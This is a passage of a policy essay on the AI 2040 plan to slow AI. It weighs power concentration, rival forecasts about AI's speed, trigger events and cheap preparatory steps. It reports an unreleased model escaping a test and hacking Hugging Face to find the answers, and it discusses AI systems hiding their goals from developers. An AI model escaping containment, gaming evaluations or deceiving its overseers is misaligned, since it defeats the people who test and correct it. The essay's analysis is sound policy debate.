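One author accepts that dropping the ban would probably lead to terrorists eventually engineering pandemics, then adds, "However, maybe that's OK," because better defences built in the early 2030s might prevent the worst outcomes. Few governments would take that chance, but the exchange shows that someone who cares most about concentration of power could keep most of Plan A and accept more misuse in return for open models.

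The plan offers a choice of companies under different governments in place of open weights. Alexander is less confident than the team that this will protect anyone from censorship. The United States can order foreign companies to block American users, and he says they always comply. People could get around the block with software that disguises their location. He suspects only the technically skilled would bother, but they are also the only people who run open models now.

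Krier objects on economic grounds. He expects companies to invent less if they have to give their discoveries away, and he compares using a ceiling on AI to spread it with calling rent control a housing policy. The authors want companies to invent less, because they would rather have progress come from adding chips. They also expect AI at the level of top human experts to spread quickly without further encouragement. Krier's comparison is fair if the aim is to maximize innovation, but it doesn't apply to this plan, which is meant to slow innovation down.

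### Who holds the pause button

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks people pay too little attention to the differences between kinds of "pause buttons", some of which concentrate power far more than others. In an assessment quoted by Mowshowitz, he says that if mutually assured compute destruction works, any one of two to five actors could cause a worldwide compute shortage that would hurt them too. He considers this a big improvement on a button that lets a few actors cut off people they dislike while exempting themselves.

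His distinction is a good basis for comparing plans, because the power to stop AI is much more dangerous when its holder doesn't have to stop too. The same four questions apply to every plan, and to letting the race continue.

| | Single US government project | International halt | Plan A | Continued race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop development? | The President, an expert board and, briefly, any technician | Governments acting together | Each government at home; the United States or China can also destroy the other's new chips | Company heads, or a president if the courts allow it |
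| Who can exempt themselves? | The government that runs the project | A government that hides chips | The two strongest governments, if they exempt each other | Whoever is ahead |
| Who can see what is happening? | The board, auditors and cleared staff | Inspectors, who can see the chips but not the research | Almost anyone, for research; possibly governments, for customers' use | Company insiders and the evaluators they invite |
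| Who can undo it? | Congress, while the project still obeys it | Any major government, by leaving | Governments can change the rules but can't withdraw published algorithms | Probably nobody, once superintelligence exists |

Hastings-Woodhouse describes how the American government could build AGI more safely in a single project, without taking a position on whether it should. Any technician could halt a training run immediately, as any worker at a Toyota factory can stop the production line. Longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people. The project would also have checkpoints, including the start of training and the first internal use of a new model. At each one, the technical team would have to show that the next step was safe, and a supermajority of an expert board would have to agree before work continued.

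Congress would create the board by law. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying the way the United States appoints the board that oversees safety at its nuclear weapons facilities. The President nominates up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no party can have more than three.

These are serious safeguards against an accident, and a single project could keep to its own safety thresholds without fearing that an American rival would ignore them. But the board would judge only whether a model is technically safe and would have no say over how the President uses it, so a president with a safe and obedient superintelligence could pass every checkpoint. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to plan for a power grab from within, but otherwise leaves concentration of power outside the report's scope.

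Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which the group calls a rough research note, concludes with great uncertainty that a single project would probably be bad because it would concentrate power. Hadshar and Davidson, who wrote the note, acknowledge that a merger would also have real advantages, since it might reduce racing among Western companies and would leave spies with fewer targets. Its effect on China could go either way, because a larger American lead might calm the race or frighten China into speeding up.

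Forethought recommends work that would help whether or not AI projects merge, rather than campaigning for a merger. A project shared among several governments might be safer than an American one, because each government would have a reason to watch the others. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines that option, though the group labels most of the series work in progress.

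Inspectors need less information to enforce an international halt than to run Plan A. They can check declared chips in person without access to anyone's algorithms, according to the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) points out that a halt would probably mean shutting data centres down until the tools for telling training from ordinary use are ready. A government couldn't easily keep its own declared data centres running without inspectors noticing.

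A halt is most likely to concentrate power when it ends. Somebody has to decide when it is safe to resume, and whoever restarts first gains a lead. A government with a covert project would already be ahead. For this reason, Barnett and Scher's medium rating for the risk of bad lock-in under a halt seems about right, although a halt does better than the other designs while it holds.

In the Plan A scenario, governments forbid a training method if a majority of nations considers it unsafe, with votes weighted by bargaining power. This weighting makes the United States and China hard to outvote, and together they could probably allow themselves a method they deny to everyone else. Smaller countries would know if research stayed public, but they might be unable to stop it.

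Buterin's praise for compute destruction also depends on how the remote switch works and whom it hurts. If it can turn off chosen chips, a government could use it to ruin one company or punish one ally, which is the kind of control he dislikes. A switch that could only turn off all the new chips at once would be much harder to abuse. Using it also has to hurt everyone about equally, and under the current proposal it wouldn't, because the United States would keep most of the protected reserves.

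In the comments on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, its writer suggests that if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China could start the destruction to gain an advantage unrelated to safety. Alternatively, Chinese leaders might refuse the whole arrangement for fear that an unstable American president would trigger it.

Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo's team wants the process to stay reversible. Governments could lower the ceiling on AI or close a data centre. But a reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post objects that total research transparency is hard to reverse, and the reader is right. If publication turned out to be a mistake, companies could stop publishing new methods, but everybody would still have the ones already published.

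**Continued racing.** Any power that Plan A gives the United States and China has to be compared with the power they already have. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. It predicts that countries without their own frontier AI will have to choose between dependency and weakness.

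Whether a race would leave only one or two winners depends on how fast AI improves. If progress stays gradual, rival companies could keep copying and limiting one another, and Naam's society of checks and balances might survive without much help. If AI research speeds up tenfold, a lead of a few months could become permanent. The outcome would then resemble a single government project, but without the board or the technician who can stop the work.

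### Where the aims conflict

Ending the race often makes it easier to spread power, because once AI capabilities are capped, publishing research mostly helps lagging companies catch up. This openness also helps outsiders enforce the cap.

Some measures help end the AI race and avoid concentrating power, with few drawbacks. In November 2026, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposed that companies regularly report how much of their compute goes to AI research, safety research and customers. Outside auditors would check the reports, ideally with government support. Governments could later use the system to enforce limits on research, but the reports alone wouldn't let anyone shut down AI systems or access private conversations.

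The aims conflict most clearly over open weights, which anyone can use and nobody can recall. They also conflict over forcing companies to publish their research. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra grants that this would require "strong-arming the world's most powerful companies" into giving up extremely valuable secrets. A government strong enough to do that could probably force them to do other things too. It would have to use its concentrated power to spread power, and then let others check how it uses the power it still has.

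The need to act quickly also conflicts with the need to prevent abuse. If an intelligence explosion could take two weeks, somebody needs to be able to stop it within days, which favours a short list of people with the authority to act, but a long list is safer against abuse. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's rule for the single project, many people can order a brief halt, but restarting takes broad agreement. This is a sensible compromise that Plan A's negotiators could borrow.

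### Disagreements about facts and about values

Much of this debate is about facts nobody can establish yet. Mowshowitz finds that people who equate controls on compute with dictatorship mostly also doubt that superintelligence is coming soon, and someone with those doubts has little reason to accept the drawbacks of controls. But whether superintelligence is coming soon and whether controls amount to dictatorship are separate questions. A commenter under *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* believes in superintelligence and is sceptical of Plan A partly for that reason.

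Another factual question is whether governments would adopt the parts of the plan that limit their own power. The next few years should provide some evidence. If the US government restricts open models and tightens control of chips without making companies disclose more, Krier's fears will look much more reasonable. If it requires disclosure first, the case for the plan will be stronger.

People could agree on all the facts and probabilities and still disagree about the plan. Suppose it cut the risk of extinction from 30 to 15 per cent but raised the risk of a lasting dictatorship from 20 to 35 per cent. Someone who thinks extinction is twice as bad as such a dictatorship should support the plan, while someone who thinks the dictatorship would be worse should oppose it.

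The authors would dispute the numbers, since they expect the plan to lower both risks compared with a race. If they are right, both of these people should support it. Even if no dictator ever appeared, the plan would still mean a loss of privacy and of open models, and people who accept all the authors' forecasts could reasonably disagree about how much that loss matters.

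## Choosing policy when people disagree about the speed of AI

Plan A, the plan in *AI 2040*, is worth its drawbacks only if superintelligence would otherwise arrive soon, and many critics think it wouldn't. Zvi, who thinks it would, says these critics should oppose Plan A and say so plainly. Governments have a harder choice because they have to act before anyone knows who is right.

### The rival forecast

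Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the main rival forecast in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to change the economy as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did, but over decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

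Their forecast depends on the gap between what AI can do and what people do with it. Researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, some people adopt the products, and organisations eventually rearrange themselves around the technology, which is the slowest stage. Factory owners gained little when they swapped steam for electricity. They took about 40 years to work out that they could send electric power wherever they needed it, and so lay out the whole factory around an assembly line. Narayanan told this story in a July keynote at a machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He thinks organisations have barely begun to rearrange themselves around AI, even in software.

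Unreliability also slows the adoption of AI. If an AI agent succeeds at 70 per cent of tasks, and always the same ones, a company can hand those over, but if it might fail at any task three times in ten, someone has to check everything. Narayanan's team found that over about two years the accuracy of leading models rose dramatically, while their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. He expects people to stay in control, much as a crane operator controls the machine that does the lifting.

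Narayanan and Kapoor call an AI takeover a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it stole them or ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. They treat an AI system's deception of its developers as an engineering problem, and expect better AI to help detect it. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes much of their argument, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control AI without aligning it. An AI system that hides its goals would also pass the early tests.

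### Why restrictions look harmful

If AI is a normal technology, the worst dangers come from people who use it to exploit or attack others. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay recommends resilience, which means preparing society to absorb and recover from shocks. This usually involves giving more people access to powerful AI, so that defenders have it too.

If only a few companies are allowed to offer powerful AI, thousands of products depend on the same models, and one flaw affects them all. Computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s because so many computers shared the same flaws. A single leak of a model's weights could also defeat the restriction. While it held, only the companies' own researchers would have the deep access that some safety work needs.

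In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) praised the essay and accepted its view of jobs, but asked what follows if it is wrong. He thought AI's unpredictable new abilities justified extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They argue that competitors can match the best models within months, so restrictions would give only months of delay unless governments kept tightening them. Governments might start with open models, then demand approval for every release, and end up controlling where researchers may work. The American government once tried to restrict encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. It later backed down, and online banking now depends on encryption.

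Narayanan and Kapoor define an extraordinary intervention as one that restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens those who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making laws. Plan A does the first two but needn't do the third. It also avoids some of their other complaints by publishing research and helping more companies catch up. But it bans new open-weight models, which they want governments to encourage for now.

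### Two objections and the evidence of late 2026

The technology writer Timothy B. Lee found *AI 2040* so implausible that he wasn't sure where to start. In a comment that Zvi quotes, he describes a chasm between people who think superintelligence implies "near-omnipotence" and people like him who don't. Narayanan makes a similar point about medicine, where a new treatment may need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials however clever an AI is.

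Zvi admits that he hasn't found an argument that persuades such people. Many of the dangers don't require omnipotence, which partly answers their doubts. A president with obedient robot soldiers could ignore the courts, even if his AI couldn't cure cancer. Lee's doubts do count against more extreme claims, such as the claim that whoever builds superintelligence first could defeat everyone else within weeks.

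Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics, asks what researchers could have learned about making Anthropic's Mythos model safe if AI development had paused in 2023. He points out that alignment has improved along with AI's abilities, and expects this to continue because customers want AI that does what they ask. He wouldn't give up property rights or hand power to new institutions without an extremely clear view of the risks and the solutions. Larsen replies that Plan A would pause AI development only when AI matches top human experts. Tabarrok answers that the plan's first recommendation is still to "Buy Time".

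Tabarrok is probably right about 2023, and this supports Larsen's choice of a later pause, when researchers would have the relevant systems to study. His argument about customers is weaker, because they will pay for AI that seems to do what they want, and a system that hides its goals would also seem to do what they want.

The evidence from 2026 supports parts of both forecasts. The American economy still looks normal: in July it was growing at an annual rate of 2.1 per cent, and unemployment was 4.2 per cent. AI research looks less normal, since METR concluded in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Both can be true because an AI company can use AI in its own research without waiting for banks and hospitals to reorganise. Slow adoption elsewhere is therefore weak evidence against an intelligence explosion.

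Narayanan accepts that his framework might fail if AI begins to improve itself and progress jumps. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say they take this possibility seriously and are testing for it. In their first tests, frontier agents wrote papers on open-ended research questions, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. In his July talk, Narayanan also doubted that AI was anywhere near the creativity of great scientific discoveries. AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems by October, which counts against his view, although he could reply that a proof is easier to check than a choice of what to research.

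### The cost of each mistake

A government can err by slowing AI down for no good reason, or by failing to slow it down when it should.

| | Governments slow AI down | Governments don't |
|---|---|---|
| **Superintelligence would otherwise arrive soon** | More time to solve alignment and spread power, but the deal might fail or collapse | Possible loss of control, or lasting rule by whoever wins the race |
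| **It wouldn't** | Later medicines and slower growth, fewer open models, and state powers that may outlast their purpose | The benefits come sooner; misuse, inequality and monopoly remain |

Let *B* be the benefit of a slowdown if superintelligence is near, after subtracting its costs, and let *C* be the harm it does if superintelligence isn't near. A slowdown is worth adopting if the probability *p* that superintelligence is near satisfies

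*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If the benefit of a slowdown is nine times the harm, a probability above 10 per cent that superintelligence is near is enough to justify it. If the two are equal, the probability has to be above 50 per cent. If a slowdown would make things worse even if superintelligence is near, the benefit, *B*, is negative and no probability justifies it. Kapoor and Narayanan come close to this last position when they argue that restricting access makes the risks of AI worse in the long run.

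Supporters of Plan A often treat the outcome in the top right of the table as so terrible that even a small probability of it should decide the policy. Zvi doesn't think this is obvious, because the downsides would be real in both worlds. Narayanan and Kapoor don't trust the calculation at all. Nobody has measurements or past cases for an AI takeover comparable to those astronomers have for asteroids. In early 2025 astronomers gave one asteroid about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, and further measurements settled the question. Forecasters' estimates of the chance of an AI takeover often differ by orders of magnitude. If the threshold for acting were 10 per cent, a forecaster who says 1 per cent and one who says 50 per cent would recommend opposite policies.

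They also argue that a government which restricts people's freedom needs reasons that reasonable people can't simply reject. They don't expect a compromise to work, because a partial slowdown might be too weak to contain a superintelligence but still strong enough to protect the largest companies from competition. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions turn out to be wrong.

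The table also leaves out the option to wait. Waiting has value when the evidence is improving, as it is here, but only if the government will still be able to act later.

### Defences that help either way

Vitalik Buterin is unsure how fast AI will advance. He would side with the critics of *AI 2040* if he were confident that AI would stay a normal technology, but would be closer to the paper's position if he were confident that superintelligence was coming in 2030. In that case, he considers its plan naive but thinks "every other option is naive squared". He therefore promotes technologies that would be useful either way, under the name d/acc. They include software that developers can mathematically prove correct, secure hardware, protection against pandemics, reliable food supplies, and better ways for the public to work out what is true.

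Other people who disagree about superintelligence also recommend similar policies. Kapoor and Narayanan want companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders more carefully, and want schools, hospitals and power grids to get AI help finding their security flaws. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which Fist, Khan and colleagues wrote for the Institute for Progress, proposes spending $80 million a year to look for new pathogens in sewage, travellers and clinics. It also proposes using AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of critical open-source software into a safer programming language.

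These defences do little to stop a race. They help more against concentration of power, because the danger of misuse is one of the best arguments for letting only a few companies have powerful AI. A country that can survive a wave of AI hacking has less need to ban open models. But defences such as better vaccines won't stop a president who controls a robot army, and as Zvi points out, none of these defences would be enough against a superintelligence.

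Companies have started some of this work. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak use frontier models to find security flaws before attackers do. Governments have done less. In May, Kapoor and Narayanan could point to no concrete federal action, even on measures both camps support, such as transparency and auditing. They blame a political system with so many places to block a decision that a presidential order looks like the only way to get anything done.

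### Triggers agreed in advance

Buterin also suggests a bargain in which both sides agree now on a list of alarming events, and agree to take a slowdown much more seriously if enough of them happen within a set period. His tentative examples are a super-pandemic, unemployment above 25 per cent, and "something involving slaughterbots". Both sides could accept, because sceptics expect none of these events to happen and worriers expect that they will. Afterwards, one side would have a stronger claim to have been right.

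At least one sceptic, a reader of Astral Codex Ten, has promised to support some level of international agreement if AI pushes economic growth above 10 per cent a year, puts more than 20 per cent of workers out of a job, or poses a proven security threat far beyond that of Mythos.

The economic triggers could come too late. Even if AI raised unemployment by one percentage point every month, which would be extraordinarily fast, it would take 20 months to put 20 per cent of workers out of a job. If AI made research ten times faster over the same period, companies would make nearly 17 years' worth of algorithmic progress. Kokotajlo's complaint that AI companies are automating their own jobs first is a reason to expect research to speed up before unemployment rises that far.

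A better trigger would measure AI research directly. Fist and colleagues want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, to set thresholds in advance. Their examples include models improving faster than a set rate, AI that can break a widely used form of encryption, and an accident with misaligned AI that causes a given amount of harm. If AI crossed a threshold, governments would consider getting companies to move researchers and compute from the riskiest research into safety, defence and the wider use of existing AI.

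People can still disagree about whether a trigger has been met. The same sceptical reader said that an AI agent escaping and secretly copying itself would be a clear line. According to 80,000 Hours, an unreleased OpenAI model used previously unknown software flaws to break out of a test in mid-2026, then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers. The model escaped, but nobody reported that it copied itself. Anthropic and METR have already had a disagreement of this kind over Anthropic's July models.

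Zvi objects that nobody has the authority to make such a bargain or to make others honour it. He notes that AI has already passed many supposed red lines with almost no reaction. A law would help, because it could name an independent body to judge the evidence and make the response automatic, so that politicians would have to vote to stop it. It could also expire if nothing had happened by a certain date, which would give sceptics something in return. But Congress can repeal a law, and an American law doesn't bind China.

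Triggers could help against both racing and the concentration of power, depending on the response they set off. A slowdown that the United States and China can both verify would address the race, but emergency powers for a president would concentrate power further. The bargain therefore has to specify the response as well as the trigger. The two countries now have a channel for discussing AI incidents, but they haven't announced what either would do after one.

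### Cheap preparation

Governments can also make a later slowdown possible without committing to one. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, Marsh looked for steps that would help under nearly any plan and felt comfortable with very few.

Marsh's first proposal is a small joint committee of the House and Senate on AGI. It would have two years to investigate what AI companies are doing and how the country should prepare for rapid progress. It could hold hearings, demand confidential documents from the companies and hire its own experts. Marsh prefers Congress because its members hold many views and don't all leave with the president. He admits that a government that understands AI better might also be better at seizing control of it, but considers this a minor drawback.

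In Marsh's second step, the government would start a register of AI chips and pay for the kits that limit a data centre to running models. It would test the kits at small sites and train a few thousand installers and auditors. AI companies would then have less reason to lobby against a deal, because they could keep serving customers.

Fist and colleagues are unsure whether slowing AI down would do more good than harm. Their 23 recommendations therefore have to meet five criteria:

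1. They target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. They slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and preferably speed it up.
3. They cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous.
4. They don't put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
5. They don't create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies.

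The third criterion covers the case where a slowdown turns out to be unnecessary (the bottom left of the table), and the fifth covers concentration of power. The list does less well on racing. Seven of the 23 recommendations aim to extend America's lead over China, which the writers think could grow from about eight months to more than two years. They argue that this would buy time and strengthen America's position in negotiations. Marsh isn't sure whether such measures help or harm. A bigger American lead might get China to negotiate if China is the reluctant side, but if America is the reluctant side, it might decide that it doesn't need a deal.

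Kokotajlo's most ambitious near-term proposal is to limit how much compute companies use for research. He told 80,000 Hours that a law might require companies to use 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers and allow 20 per cent for research and development. If a company now uses half its compute for research, the limit would cut its research compute by 60 per cent. If its workforce stayed the same and labour and compute mattered equally, research would slow by about 37 per cent. But if the company's total compute doubled every year, its research compute would return to the old level in about 16 months.

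The limit would therefore gain some time, though not a decade. Sceptics might dislike it less than other restrictions because it leaves more compute for customers, which should make AI cheaper and help it spread. Companies would try to pass off research as serving customers, so the limit would need something like the audited reports on compute that Lifland proposed in November. Kokotajlo thinks the idea is more feasible than people in Washington expect, and says some researchers at the AI companies are interested.

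| Step | Against racing | Against concentration | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint committee on AGI | Indirectly, by preparing Congress for a deal | Yes, through hearings and subpoenas | A proposal |
| Chip register | Yes, a deal needs one | Little | Chipmakers have to check their customers; a bill would require checks on where chips are |
| Kits that prevent training | Yes | Little | No mature technology; perhaps 50 people worldwide work on verification |
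| Disclosure and protection for whistleblowers | Somewhat | Yes | Laws in California and New York make companies publish safety frameworks; Congress had several bills before it in the summer |
| Shared US–China guidelines | Yes | Little | The two governments agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue |
| Limit on research compute | Yes, for as long as it binds | Somewhat, by giving customers more of the compute | A proposal |

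Fist and colleagues point out that neither state law would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack on Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July, would require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving models they use only internally.
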